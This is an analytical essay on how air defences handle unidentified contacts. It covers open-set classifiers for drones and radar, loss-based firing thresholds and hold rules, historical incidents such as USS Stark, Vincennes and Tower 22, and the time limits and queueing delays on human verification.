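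The delivery drone's scores were 6, 1 and 0, with the 6 for "attack drone". If it is so far from the average attack drone that OpenMax removes 70% of that top score, "attack drone" keeps 1.8 and "unknown" gets 4.2. Softmax then gives "unknown" 87% and "attack drone" 8%, down from 99.1%.

Gao and colleagues extended the method by generating artificial signals, keeping those that the network misclassified, and retraining its last layer to treat them as unknown. They used real recordings of 24 types of drone and flight controller, plus background noise. They trained on 20 of these 25 classes and withheld five. The system correctly identified 95.1% of the known signals and rejected 96.1% of the new ones. Standard OpenMax on the same network identified 95.2% and rejected 93.8%.

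A rival method called S3R rejected 99.2% of the new signals in the same test. But it correctly identified only 90.9% of the known ones, and below 80% for three known DJI models. If those were the three models that friendly troops fly, the 90.9% average would understate how often the system failed to recognise friendly drones.

The recordings include stretches with no drone signal, and the main results depend on software that removes them. Without it, the share of new signals that the system rejected fell from 96.1% to 65.0%, while its accuracy on known signals hardly changed, at 94.6%. A test on known drones alone would not have revealed the drop. The ability to reject can also disappear when engineers replace a component. A method called UIOS rejected 93.9% of new signals with its own network but none with Gao and colleagues' network, although its accuracy on known signals was still 94.0%.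 An acceptance test therefore has to include types that the developers left out of training, and the buyer should repeat it after every change to the software.

Even the best of these systems could make mostly false rejections in service. The published figures imply that Gao and colleagues' system rejected almost 5% of known signals. In the test, where a fifth of the classes were new, 84% of the signals it rejected were new. If only 10 of every 1,000 contacts near the airfield were new types, the system would reject about 10 of those and about 47 known drones. Only about one rejection in six would then be a new type. The rest would be known drones, many of them presumably friendly or civilian.

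### Radar tests and AUROC

Radar can also help identify aircraft through a high-resolution range profile, which shows how strongly the parts of an aircraft at different distances reflect the radar pulse. This gives a rough outline along the line of sight, but jamming adds false peaks and noise. In *JointHRRP-Net*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a network that separates the aircraft's echo from the jamming before classifying it. They then applied OpenMax and tested the system on nine known types of aircraft and three new ones. The system accepted 99.75% of the known aircraft and correctly identified 96.3% of them. For the new aircraft, they report a different measure, an AUROC of 90.5%.

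AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen new contact gets a higher "strangeness" score than a randomly chosen known one. A perfect method scores 100% and random guessing scores 50%. For example, say three known aircraft get strangeness scores of 1, 2 and 4, and two new ones get 3 and 5. The new aircraft has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a new and a known aircraft, so the AUROC is 83%.

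The threshold is a separate choice. Rejecting everything above 2.5 catches both new aircraft but also rejects a known one. Rejecting everything above 4.5 keeps all the known aircraft but accepts a new one. The AUROC is 83% in both cases because it measures how well the scores rank the contacts, not how the system performs at a particular threshold. So Zhao and colleagues' 90.5% doesn't show how many new aircraft their system rejected at the setting that accepted 99.75% of known ones. A setting that accepts nearly every known aircraft is likely to accept a fair number of new ones too.

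Their open-set test was also entirely simulated. They had measured radar profiles of only three types of aircraft, which they used for a closed-set test where the network was 96.3% accurate. Both tests used computer-simulated jamming.

Kulhandjian and Aslanyan (2026) report a much weaker result in *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification via 5G Micro-Doppler*. They simulated a receiver that picks up mobile-phone signals reflected from drones and measures the frequency changes that the rotor blades cause. The data covered five types of drone, plus birds, and the researchers withheld one, two or three of these classes from training. Accuracy on the known classes was between 93% and 97%. The AUROC for detecting the new ones was 24.5% with one class withheld, 48.9% with two and 56.4% with three, where guessing would score about 50%. When only a racing drone was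 withheld, the system usually ranked it as more familiar than the classes in the training data.

The researchers consider it more important how well the system sorts new drones into separate types, and it did this very well in one test with two new types. But sorting helps only after the system has noticed that a drone is new, which it mostly failed to do in these tests. The paper shows that a system can be highly accurate on known types and have almost no ability to detect new ones.

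### New types that closely resemble known ones

The hardest cases are objects outside the training data that resemble a known type so closely that the classifier accepts them with high confidence. Chen and colleagues call these near-known unknowns. An error rate averaged over all unknown objects understates the problem. In a test on photographs of birds, a classifier that relied on the top softmax percentage accepted 16.3% of all new species as known ones, but 44.2% of the new birds to which it had given at least 90% confidence. These errors matter most in a system that sends only its doubtful cases to a person, because nobody would check them.

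Upgrading a classifier can make it better at identifying known types but make its most confident answers about new types less trustworthy. On photographs of 50 known and 50 new aircraft variants, a stronger image network raised the share of known aircraft that the system correctly identified and accepted from 10.1% to 49.5%. The share of high-confidence new aircraft that it accepted also rose, from 48.4% to 86.9%. The two networks were confident about different photographs, so the high-confidence figures do not compare performance on identical pictures.

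Moving the threshold helps, but at a price. The same aircraft photographs show how much, with three ways of deciding what to reject:

| Method and setting | Known aircraft rejected | New aircraft accepted | High-confidence new aircraft accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax percentage, default | 47.5% | 31.1% | 86.9% |
| Top softmax percentage, stricter | 69.8% | 11.6% | 32.6% |
| ViM, same strictness | 69.8% | 7.8% | 9.7% |
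| ViM, default | 83.7% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| EGUR-A | 69.8% | 8.8% | 7.1% |

ViM measures how much of an image does not fit the patterns the known types share. Chen and colleagues' own method, EGUR-A, checks whether the image lies close to the training examples of the type the classifier proposes, and clearly closer to them than to any other type's. Failing one check counts against the label even if the image passes the others. EGUR-A combines these checks with a measure like ViM's.

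EGUR-A accepted the fewest high-confidence new aircraft at the strictness where all three methods can be compared. But it rejected 69.8% of the known aircraft, and correctly identified and accepted only 27.0% of them. An air defence system that failed to recognise two-thirds of friendly aircraft would be of little use for identifying them. Telling similar variants apart in photographs is unusually hard, and these rates would not carry over to a military radar. The trade-off would still apply there, because with any fixed set of scores a stricter threshold never rejects fewer known contacts.

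Changing the threshold cannot prevent every error. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Known Meets Unknown* that distance-based methods cannot reliably separate new objects from a known type when they fall within the region that type occupies. If a delivery drone uses the same motors, airframe and radio as an attack drone, its signal may lie near the centre of the attack drone's cluster. A threshold tight enough to exclude it would exclude most attack drones too. The system then needs different evidence, such as a camera image that shows what the drone is carrying.

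None of these experiments was a field trial. The radio recordings came from real drones, but Gao and colleagues used those made indoors, five metres from the receiver, or outdoors at close range. They left out the medium- and long-range recordings because some of the signals were too weak or missing. Those are the ranges at which a defender would most like an answer. They also assumed that only one drone was transmitting at a time. Kulhandjian and Aslanyan leave flight-test data from a wider variety of drones to future work.

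The tests also differ from war in that the researchers chose which types to withhold and did not disguise the withheld drones. An enemy can choose a drone because it resembles a friendly or civilian one, or modify it until it does. The published rejection rates are therefore better read as results under favourable conditions than as forecasts of performance in war.

### What a rejection is evidence of

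When a classifier rejects a contact, the contact's signal differs from the training examples. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two causes of such a difference, a new class and a known class in changed conditions. It gives the examples of a fox shown to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs, and a dog in a raincoat shown to one trained on pictures of dogs on grass. A targeting system may reject both an enemy drone of a new design, which is like the fox, and a friendly drone with a new camera under its wing, which may be like the dog in the raincoat.

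The training data can also change while the drone stays the same. Liu and colleagues' system groups rejected signals into possible new types, then retrains itself to recognise them. In their tests, 92% of signals fell in a group dominated by their own type. Some drones were split between two groups, in one case probably because the drone's signal differed between hovering, recording and navigating. After retraining, the network identified about 98% of signals from the new types. But when it retrained without any examples of the old types, its accuracy on those fell to zero. Keeping five signals from each old type restored it to 100%. An update that omits the old examples could therefore leave a system unable to identify a friendly drone it had previously recognised.

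Whether a rejection suggests a hostile contact depends on whose drones are in the training data. Suppose again that 2% of contacts near the airfield are hostile, and apply Bayes' rule to two invented sets of training data:

| Training data | Hostile contacts rejected | Other contacts rejected | Probability that a rejected contact is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly friendly and civilian drones | 60% | 5% | 20% |
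| Mostly captured enemy drones | 10% | 60% | 0.3% |

A rejection raises the probability that a contact is hostile from 2% to 20% with the first set, but lowers it to 0.3% with the second. The operator would see the same message in both cases, so "unrecognised" by itself supports neither a hostile nor a neutral label.

There is a reasonable case for choosing the first set deliberately. A military can record all its own drones, ask its allies for recordings of theirs and add the common civilian models, so that a rejection means "probably not one of ours". That would be useful evidence, but in this example four out of five rejected contacts are still not hostile. The 20% figure also depends on the share of enemy drones that the classifier rejects, which nobody can measure for drones the enemy has not yet used. The opposite policy, treating every rejected contact as neutral, would give an attacker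 a reason to modify its drones until the classifier rejected them. The choice of default also depends on how much harm each mistake would do, which a classifier's percentages do not include.

Even a correct type label may not show which side a drone is on, because some allied drones are identical to the enemy's. The software should record the type and the identity label separately. When the classifier finds no matching type, the software should record the type as "not recognised" and assign the identity label only after the remaining checks. It should record a signal too weak to classify as "not tested", like an IFF query that the radar never sent. Otherwise, some rejections will reflect only the drone's distance from the receiver.

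## The errors each default produces

Whether to fire on a contact depends on the probability that it is hostile and on how much harm each possible mistake would do, which can differ greatly. A false engagement may kill everyone aboard an airliner, and a missed threat may sink a ship. On the same evidence, a default that makes one of these mistakes rarer makes the other more common. The US Navy made both in the Persian Gulf within 14 months. In 1987 the frigate Stark did not fire on an approaching Iraqi fighter, which hit the ship with missiles, and in 1988 the cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner.

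### The loss table

Call the probability that a contact is hostile p, the cost of a false engagement C_false and the cost of a missed threat C_miss. In its simplest form, the choice has four outcomes:

| | Contact is hostile | Contact is not hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | 0 | C_false |
| Do not fire | C_miss | 0 |

The zeros assume that a right decision costs nothing and that a shot always stops a hostile contact. Firing is a mistake only if the contact is not hostile, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × C_false. Not firing is a mistake only if the contact is hostile, so its expected loss is p × C_miss. Firing is therefore the better choice when

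(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

The right-hand side is the firing threshold. It depends only on how many times worse one mistake is than the other. Someone has to decide that ratio, but doesn't need to put a price on a life or a ship. The table applies three such judgements to two contacts from the earlier IFF example. One was only silent and had a 29% chance of being hostile. The other was silent and on an attack-like course, and had a 71% chance.

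| Judgement about the costs | C_false to C_miss | Threshold | Contact at 29% | Contact at 71% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A missed threat is four times as bad | 1 to 4 | 0.2 | Fire | Fire |
| Both mistakes are equally bad | 1 to 1 | 0.5 | Do not fire | Fire |
| A false engagement is nine times as bad | 9 to 1 | 0.9 | Do not fire | Do not fire |

Commanders who agree about the evidence can still give different orders if they disagree about how much worse a false engagement is than a missed threat. Rules of engagement that require 95% confidence before a crew may fire imply that a false engagement is 19 times as bad, whether or not the person who wrote them thought of it that way.

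C_false is an average over everything the contact might be if it is not hostile. A mistake does little harm if the only other possibilities are birds and the base's own drones, but it could kill hundreds of people if one of them is an airliner. A single threshold for all unidentified contacts is therefore too cautious for some of them and too aggressive for others.

### When to hold

The loss table leaves out the option of waiting. C. K. Chow, an engineer who studied machines that read printed characters, worked out when such a machine should reject a smudged letter instead of guessing. Applied to targeting, Chow's rule is to hold fire when the cost of holding, C_hold, is lower than the expected loss from firing and also lower than the expected loss from not firing. This gives a band of probabilities:

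C_hold ÷ C_miss < p < 1 − C_hold ÷ C_false

If either mistake carries a loss of 100 and holding carries a loss of 10, the system should hold any contact between 10% and 90%. For the contact at 71%, the expected loss is 29 from firing and 71 from not firing, so holding is better than either.

As the aircraft gets closer, waiting becomes more dangerous. If the penalty for holding rises to 35, the band shrinks to between 35% and 65%, so the system should fire on the contact at 71% and leave the one at 29% alone. At a penalty of 50, the band disappears and the ordinary threshold of 50% applies to every contact.

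A reading machine can pass a smudged letter to a clerk, who will usually read it correctly at a known cost. Holding fire is less predictable, so C_hold has to include both the chance that the contact attacks during the wait and the chance that the later decision is also wrong. If no further check is available, waiting adds risk without providing any information.

### A thousand unidentified contacts

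A default applies when there is no more evidence about an individual contact. The best estimate of p is then the share of similar contacts that turn out to be hostile. In an invented example, 1,000 contacts near the airfield remain unidentified after every routine check, and 20 of them are hostile. A camera check, which there is time for only under a hold, confirms 18 of those 20 as hostile but also wrongly confirms 1% of the others.

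| Default | False engagements | Missed threats |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile, and the system acts on it | 980 | 0 |
| Neutral | 0 | 20 |
| Held, then fire if the camera confirms | 10 | 2 |

The hostile default does less harm than the neutral one only if 20 missed threats are worse than 980 false engagements, that is, if one missed threat is more than 49 times as bad as one false engagement. The threshold formula gives the same result, since a ratio of 1 to 49 puts the threshold at 2%.

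Even then, the zero in the first row is too low, because no battery has 1,000 missiles. If the airfield has 100 missiles and fires them at the first 100 contacts to arrive, it will on average hit two hostile contacts and 98 others. It will then have none left for the other 18 hostile contacts, so a hostile default can produce missed threats as well as false engagements.

Whether holding is the best policy, as it looks in the table, also depends on how bad each kind of error is. Of the 28 contacts that the camera confirms, 18 are hostile, so a confirmed contact is about 64% likely to be hostile. That is enough to fire at a threshold of 0.2 or 0.5 but not at 0.9. A commander who considers a false engagement nine times as bad as a missed threat would need a better camera or another check before preferring holding to the neutral default.

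### USS Stark

On the evening of 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi Mirage F-1 fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at USS Stark and killed 37 of its crew. An American radar aircraft had told the ship about the plane more than an hour earlier. The radar aircraft had evaluated the plane as "unidentified, assumed friendly, assumed Iraqi", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Claims Stark Violated War Zone, Pentagon Says* (1987).

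According to the investigation report that the US Navy (2018) released under a freedom of information request, a radar operator on board detected the aircraft at about 21:01 and entered an "Air Unknown" symbol. Within about four minutes the ship had correctly reported it to headquarters as an Iraqi F-1. Another American ship, Coontz, had been reporting that the aircraft was flying a ship attack profile, and intelligence messages had warned of indiscriminate Iraqi attacks. But the crew on watch assumed that the fighter would pass harmlessly, no closer than 11 nautical miles, and prepared to collect data for a routine report.

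When the aircraft was 43 nautical miles away, the operator asked to send it a standard radio warning. The officer in charge of the watch replied, "No, wait". The fighter turned towards the ship at about 21:05, when it was just over 32 miles away, and nobody in the control room noticed. It fired its first missile at about 21:07. Stark first challenged it by radio a minute later. Both missiles hit at about 21:09, and the ship never fired a weapon.

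The crew knew the aircraft's type and nationality but misjudged what it would do, so a better classifier would not have prevented this. At 21:01, it was reasonable to think an attack was unlikely. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article, neither Iran nor Iraq had attacked an American warship, Iraq was practically an ally, and the flight profile was typical. The aircraft's turn at 21:05 should have raised the crew's estimate, but by then nobody was looking for a reason to change their minds. A neutral default therefore needs a list of events that end it and a process that monitors for them.

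The default was only one of several failures. The captain was in his cabin, the weapons control position was empty, and a technician who operated the ship's last-defense gun had left the room. The Navy's investigator concluded that the combat system could have defended the ship "if properly employed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*.

### How the rules changed

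The rules of engagement gave Stark's captain the right and the responsibility to defend the ship, and did not require him to wait. They included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack," which also appears in the rules that applied to Vincennes a year later.

The revision after Stark mainly changed the emphasis of the rules. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) that the revised rules clarified commanders' authority to act when a contact showed hostile intent, and stressed that they did not have to wait to be shot at. The United States also warned airlines and governments in the region that aircraft which failed to answer its warships might be at risk.

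Separate instructions from the local task force made "unknown assumed enemy" the default label for all tracks originating in Iran. The closest equivalent in the current NATO vocabulary is "suspect". The label did not authorise firing. The rules still required positive identification before a ship declared an aircraft hostile and engaged it, except when the aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. A captain could therefore fire on an unidentified aircraft if its behaviour looked threatening, and the label encouraged crews to see it that way.

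### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Iranian fighters also used the Bandar Abbas airport. The ship's radar detected the airliner at 47 nautical miles, and the airliner received the standard label, which Crowe quotes as "unidentified assumed hostile". A sailor then picked up a single military IFF reply of a kind associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and the crew relabelled the track as an F-14.

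The airliner was transmitting a civilian code throughout. The military reply may have come from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The weather was carrying signals unusually far, and an operator had to move the interrogator's range setting by hand to follow the airliner.

Vincennes sent five warnings on the military distress frequency and four on the civilian one, and got no answer. The silence was weak evidence that the aircraft was hostile, because the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were addressing, and the task force had briefed its ships that neither Iranian nor commercial aircraft would answer on the military frequency.

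The captain, Will Rogers, had told his headquarters that he intended to fire at 20 miles, but he held back because the ship had detected no radar signals from a fighter. An operator then began reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the ship's recordings show that the aircraft was climbing the whole time. Rogers fired, and two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, about eight miles from the ship, killing all 290 people aboard. Just over seven minutes had passed between the first detection and the decision to fire, and Rogers had known of the aircraft for about four of them.

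Senior officers disagreed about which errors mattered. Crowe thought that without the F-14 report, the airliner would have kept its original label and the crew would probably have acted the same way. He made the same argument in public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. He also doubted that the altitude report was decisive, whereas General George Crist, who led US Central Command, wrote that the final report of a descent "may have been pivotal". If Crowe is right, the default label was nearly enough to bring the airliner down, and correcting the later mistakes would not have saved it.

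Crowe thought Rogers could suspect the aircraft "until proved otherwise. The proof never came." But it is hard to see what proof the airliner could have offered in the time available. It was inside its air corridor, but Crowe noted that an attacker might use a corridor too. He gave little weight to IFF replies for the same reason. Answering the radio would have helped, and Crowe blamed the crew for not monitoring the civilian distress frequency.

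Rogers could not tell from the label whether this aircraft was an airliner or a fighter, because every track from Iran received it. The day's schedule listed civilian departures from Bandar Abbas under six flight numbers, while F-14s had flown about one patrol a day from there in the previous week. On those numbers alone, a departing aircraft was more likely to be an airliner than an F-14. But Flight 655 was 27 minutes late, and the gun battle made a military flight more likely than on a quiet day, since Iranian fighters had taken off from the same airfield during a battle in April. The schedule was not enough to rule out a fighter, but it was a reason to doubt the label.

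A crew with different assumptions may have reached the opposite conclusion. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* says the nearby frigate Sides judged the same aircraft non-hostile seconds before Vincennes fired. This is a secondary account, but it agrees with the Pentagon's report that data from Sides showed a normal civilian flight.

### What the investigation recommended

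Both endorsing officers concluded that Rogers had acted reasonably on the information he had, but they also supported several changes. Crowe wanted a formal procedure for designating targets wherever airliners fly, and he wanted senior air-defence officers on the ship to confirm or reject important reports, such as a descent, especially just before firing. He also suggested that the ship's large screens, which could not show altitude in real time, indicate whether a contact was climbing or descending. Crist proposed that the Navy study how stress affects crews.

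Crist made the change most relevant to defaults when he directed the task force to correct its guidance that "all" tracks from Iran were "unknown assumed enemy". This would reduce false engagements, but on its own it would make a missed threat like Stark's more likely. A better altitude display, by contrast, can reduce both kinds of error because it improves the evidence.

The death tolls allow a rough comparison of the two errors. If a false engagement kills 290 people and a missed threat kills 37, the threshold is 290 ÷ 327, or 89%. Rogers could not have known either number. A missile hit on his ship might have killed far more than 37 people, and a non-hostile aircraft might have carried far fewer than 290. But the calculation shows how high the threshold becomes if the contact may be a full airliner and every life counts equally.

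### Tower 22

Early accounts of these incidents can be badly wrong. In his first public statement on Flight 655, Crowe said that it was flying at more than 500 miles an hour, diving and outside its usual corridor. The investigation found that it was flying more slowly, climbing and inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

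On 28 January 2024, a drone hit the living quarters at Tower 22, a small American outpost in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70. The next day, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) quoted unnamed officials who said that the crew might have confused the attacking drone with an American one returning at the same time. This would have been a false "friend" label. Officials then told reporters that the drone had probably flown too low to be detected. The Spokesman-Review noted that this appeared to undermine the earlier explanation.

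The Army's investigation supported neither account in full. According to The Washington Post (2025), which obtained part of the report, radar picked up an unknown object approaching from the south about four minutes before the explosion. The crew and their surveillance camera were following the American drone as it landed. Investigators blamed a "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft". The crew said they had seen no drone on their screens, only two objects that they took for birds or thought too distant to matter.

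The American drone seems to have distracted the crew, but the investigation did not find that they mistook the attacker for it. The contact was therefore still pending, so no default for unknown contacts could have helped. In practice, an unevaluated contact was treated like a neutral one.

The crew could have told everyone to take cover, which would have taken little time and required no certainty about the contact. They could not have shot the drone down even if it had been labelled hostile, because the base had only electronic systems for disabling drones or disrupting their flight. The Army had refused the base's request for an air defence system that could shoot drones down.

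The loss table can be applied separately to the decision to sound an alarm. If a missed warning is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for sounding the alarm is 1%, even if the threshold for firing is 90%. Since 2% of the 1,000 invented contacts are hostile, every contact would trigger an alarm, or 50 alarms for each real attack. Soldiers would soon stop running to the shelters. False alarms do more harm as they are repeated, so even a response that does little harm once needs some evidence behind it, such as a contact heading straight for the base.

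### The best case for each default

The hostile default is easiest to justify on a ship under missile attack. Crowe said the Iranian Silkworm missile had a flight time of seconds, and a single hit can kill dozens of people. Few innocent objects fly as fast and as low as an anti-ship missile. In a raid where half of such contacts are missiles, p is already 0.5, well above a threshold of 0.2. A cautious default would also worsen ordinary confusion. A lookout on Stark saw a bright light on the horizon as the first Exocet approached, and the crew initially identified it as a surface contact.

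This argument applies only during an attack, and only to contacts that fly like missiles. A hostile default needs narrow criteria, which the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado lacked. It also needs an end time so that it does not outlast the raid.

In airspace with airliners, the neutral default is easiest to defend. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the Oman air traffic centre in one week of July 1988, according to the US Department of Defense report. If one attacker were hidden among them, evidence would have to multiply the odds that a given contact was the attacker by about 440 to reach a threshold of 0.2, and by about 16,000 to reach 0.9. The silence and attack-like course in the earlier example multiplied the odds by only 120, which would leave the probability at about 6%. A hostile default would apply in thousands of cases where the evidence came nowhere near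 justifying it. But with a neutral default the crew may stop watching, as on Stark, so the contact should stay neutral only while it keeps behaving like an airliner.

A hold combined with an early alarm suits drones over a base. Many drones are slow enough for the crew to make another check, for instance by pointing a camera at the unknown contact. The case for firing early is stronger here than around airliners because shooting down a friendly drone usually kills nobody. If the camera shows that the contact is uncrewed and no friendly drone is due, even a modest probability of attack can justify a shot, provided the debris will not fall on people. If the contact might be a light aircraft with someone aboard, a modest probability is no longer enough.

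For vehicles in a town, the best default is neutral, with continued observation of any that look suspicious. Nearly all vehicles there belong to civilians and have no transponders. A drone can often hold fire and follow one for a long time at little risk to anyone, whereas engaging one by mistake can kill civilians. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike on a white Toyota in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children and an aid worker employed by an American organisation. The US Air Force's inspector general attributed the strike to a series of errors, including a failure to notice a child just beforehand, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021). The case shows how much harm a false engagement in a town can do, though it does not test an automatic default, because people chose the target.

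The case for a hostile default is stronger at a checkpoint, where a car bomb may be seconds away. But a driver who has not understood a signal to stop looks much the same as an attacker, and barriers can delay a car without killing anyone. The legal presumption that people are civilians in cases of doubt is also a reason against a hostile default in a town.

### An enemy who knows the default

The main objection to a lenient default is that an enemy will learn to exploit it. If a system does not fire on contacts that look like airliners, attackers have a reason to imitate them. The Pentagon's investigation found that Iranian military aircraft had used civilian IFF codes and at times followed commercial routes, and that Iraqi aircraft had flown along airways to attack ships. The task force's standing orders described the most serious threat as a suicide attack by a craft that behaved normally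 until the last moment. At Tower 22, the militants may have timed their drone to arrive as the American one was landing.

Evidence loses its value once an enemy can copy it. If attackers can imitate airliners perfectly, flying in a corridor with a civilian code makes a contact neither less nor more likely to be hostile. The probability that it is hostile is then the share of attackers among all the contacts that look like airliners. For this to reach a threshold of 20% in the Oman traffic, about 440 attackers a week would have to hide among the 1,775 commercial flights. If a missed threat were 99 times as bad as a false engagement, the threshold would be 1%, and about 18 attackers a week would be enough. Disguise alone therefore does not justify firing on everything in a corridor, although the share of attackers could grow if the enemy finds that the trick works.

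An enemy can also exploit a strict default by sending cheap decoys to use up the defenders' missiles, or by flying near airliners in the hope that the defenders will shoot one down. And if the default gives an aircraft no credit for keeping to a corridor, using a civilian code or climbing normally, civilian pilots have little reason to do any of these things for the defenders' sake.

A ship that withholds fire can also take other steps. Stark's crew could have challenged the fighter at 43 miles, called the ship's captain, filled the empty weapons position and prepared the decoys without deciding that the aircraft was hostile. The task force's rules listed other steps short of firing at the contact, including lights, flares, warning shots and locking on with a fire-control radar. Only some of these produce useful evidence. For example, airliners normally have no equipment to detect a radar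 lock, so a crew can learn nothing from their failure to react to one.

The objection is strongest when the enemy can attack from beyond the range at which anyone can check a contact's identity. An Exocet has a nominal range of 38 nautical miles, and Stark had about two minutes between the fighter's turn and its first launch. A lenient default lets such an attacker fire first, and the defenders must then stop the missile.

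## How long a contact can be held

A hold helps only if someone can finish checking the contact while a weapon can still stop it. The time available for this is the decision window. For a contact that flies straight in at a steady speed:

decision window = (detection range − last firing range) ÷ speed

The last firing range is the contact's distance at the last moment when a shot can still stop it. It has to allow for the interceptor's flight, because the contact keeps coming in the meantime. Three contacts approaching the airfield, with invented figures, leave very different amounts of time:

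| Contact | Speed | Detection range | Last firing range | Decision window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 250 m/s | 60 km | 10 km | 200 seconds |
| Missile | 300 m/s | 25 km | 10 km | 50 seconds |
| Drone | 50 m/s | 15 km | 2 km | 260 seconds |

The drone is so slow that it leaves the most time, even though the radar detects it at a quarter of the aircraft's range. But a drone that flies low enough to escape detection until 5 km leaves only 60 seconds. If the aircraft can launch a missile from 40 km, the defenders have at most 80 seconds to stop the aircraft before it launches.

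A crew that waits until the last range at which it can fire also gets only one shot. If each shot has an 80% chance of stopping the aircraft, two independent shots have a 96% chance. Firing at 20 km to leave time for a second shot cuts the window from 200 seconds to 160.

Published figures for real systems are mostly reaction times, not windows. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) reports that the British Rapier missile system takes six seconds from detecting a target to launching. Robertson, an officer of the destroyer USS Carney, told Task & Purpose that his crew in the Red Sea took nine to 20 seconds from start to finish, including deciding whether a missile was inbound and in range and making sure that nobody was on deck. In the invented missile case, this would leave 30 to 41 seconds for all other checks.

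Some contacts can't be held long enough for a person to check them. Active protection systems shoot down anti-tank missiles just before they hit a vehicle. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds can stop only missiles launched from at least 400 metres away. These systems identify threats by speed and trajectory, so their designers have to decide beforehand which speeds and trajectories count as a threat.

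### Checks that fit in the window

Accounts of real engagements rarely include how long each check took. The times below are assumptions for the airfield, except the fighter's time, which is calculated from the speeds.

| Check | Time | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the IFF query | 5 seconds | Adds nothing if the equipment at either end is broken |
| Radio warning, with time to answer | 30 seconds | Needs a crew listening on that frequency |
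| Camera or second radar | 40 seconds | Needs a clear view of the contact |
| Fighter already over the airfield | 110 seconds to reach the aircraft | Needs a fighter in the right place |

The first three steps take 75 seconds one after another, which is too long if the contact is a missile. Running them at the same time takes 40 seconds and leaves the crew ten seconds to fire. The software should point the camera immediately instead of waiting for the IFF result. It can skip the radio warning for anything that flies like a missile, since a missile has nobody aboard to answer.

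The fighter in the table flies out at 300 m/s and meets the aircraft after about 110 seconds. Its pilot then has 90 seconds to look at the aircraft before it reaches the last firing range. A fighter parked on the runway might not take off in time, so positioning matters. FPRI's *Drones and Mass Salvo Attacks* (2025) reports that American forces defending the Al Tanf base in Syria needed "a couple of iterations" to position their fighters correctly. A fighter can also check a contact from a distance. In Warrior Maven's *Red Sea Navy Commander Details Air-to-Air Kills of Houthi Drone Attacks*, a US commander describes a ship sending its track to a fighter, which aims a narrow radar beam at the contact to identify it better.

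Holding a contact longer wastes time if the check cannot work. The Washington Times (2025) reported that before the cruiser Gettysburg fired on two friendly jets in December 2024, a shift change had brought in operators who did not know the ship's IFF was malfunctioning. The jets appeared on their screens as unknown. If the fault lay in the ship's own set, querying the jets again would probably have produced the same result. Link 16, the data network that connects ships and fighters, had also been down for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times.

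A held contact needs at least one check that does not rely on the equipment that caused the original doubt. On USS Gettysburg, investigators found "multiple data points" that should already have identified the jets as friendly, so better use of that evidence may have helped the crew more than extra time.

### When waiting is worth its cost

Early in the window, waiting often adds little risk. For example, an aircraft 60 km away that carries only bombs cannot yet hit the airfield. Later, waiting for another check is justified only if its benefit outweighs the risk that the contact attacks first.

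The silent contact on an attack-like course had a 71% chance of being hostile. If firing on a contact that isn't hostile and failing to fire on one that is each have a loss of 100, firing at once has an expected loss of 29. The camera in the earlier example confirmed 90% of hostile contacts and wrongly confirmed 1% of the others. Waiting for the camera's result and acting on it has an expected loss of about 7 if a hostile contact cannot do its damage during the check. If a hostile contact can, waiting is still better as long as the chance of it doing so is below about one in three.

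A worse camera might confirm only 60% of hostile contacts and wrongly confirm 20% of the others. If it failed to confirm this contact, the probability would fall to 55%, which is still above the firing threshold of 50%. The crew would fire whatever the camera showed, so waiting for it would add risk without affecting the decision. Before starting a hold, software can test whether any possible result of a check would change the decision, and not wait for the check if none would.

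### Contacts waiting in a queue

The discussion so far applies when the check starts as soon as the contact appears. When one person has to verify many contacts, most of the window for checking a contact can pass before that person looks at it.

Let one verifier need 40 seconds per contact on average, while contacts arrive at random at an average of one a minute. The verifier could handle 1.5 a minute, so there seems to be time to spare. Yet the average contact gets its result 120 seconds after it arrives, 80 of them spent waiting. The formulas for this simple queue are:

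average time to a result = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

share taking longer than t = e^(−(μ − λ)t)

Here λ is the number of arrivals per minute and μ is the number of contacts the verifier can handle per minute. With λ = 1 and μ = 1.5, a contact takes two minutes on average, and 19% of contacts take longer than the aircraft's 200 seconds. If λ rises to 1.4, the average rises to 10 minutes and the share to 72%. This 40% increase in arrivals makes the average time five times as long because the verifier has almost no spare capacity to clear contacts that arrive close together.

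The formulas assume that contacts arrive independently at a steady average rate and that one verifier takes them in order of arrival. They also assume that check times follow an exponential distribution, so most are shorter than 40 seconds and a few are much longer. Finally, they assume that every contact stays in the queue until it has a result, and that the queue has run long enough for the average delay to level off. At 1.5 arrivals a minute or more, the delay keeps growing.

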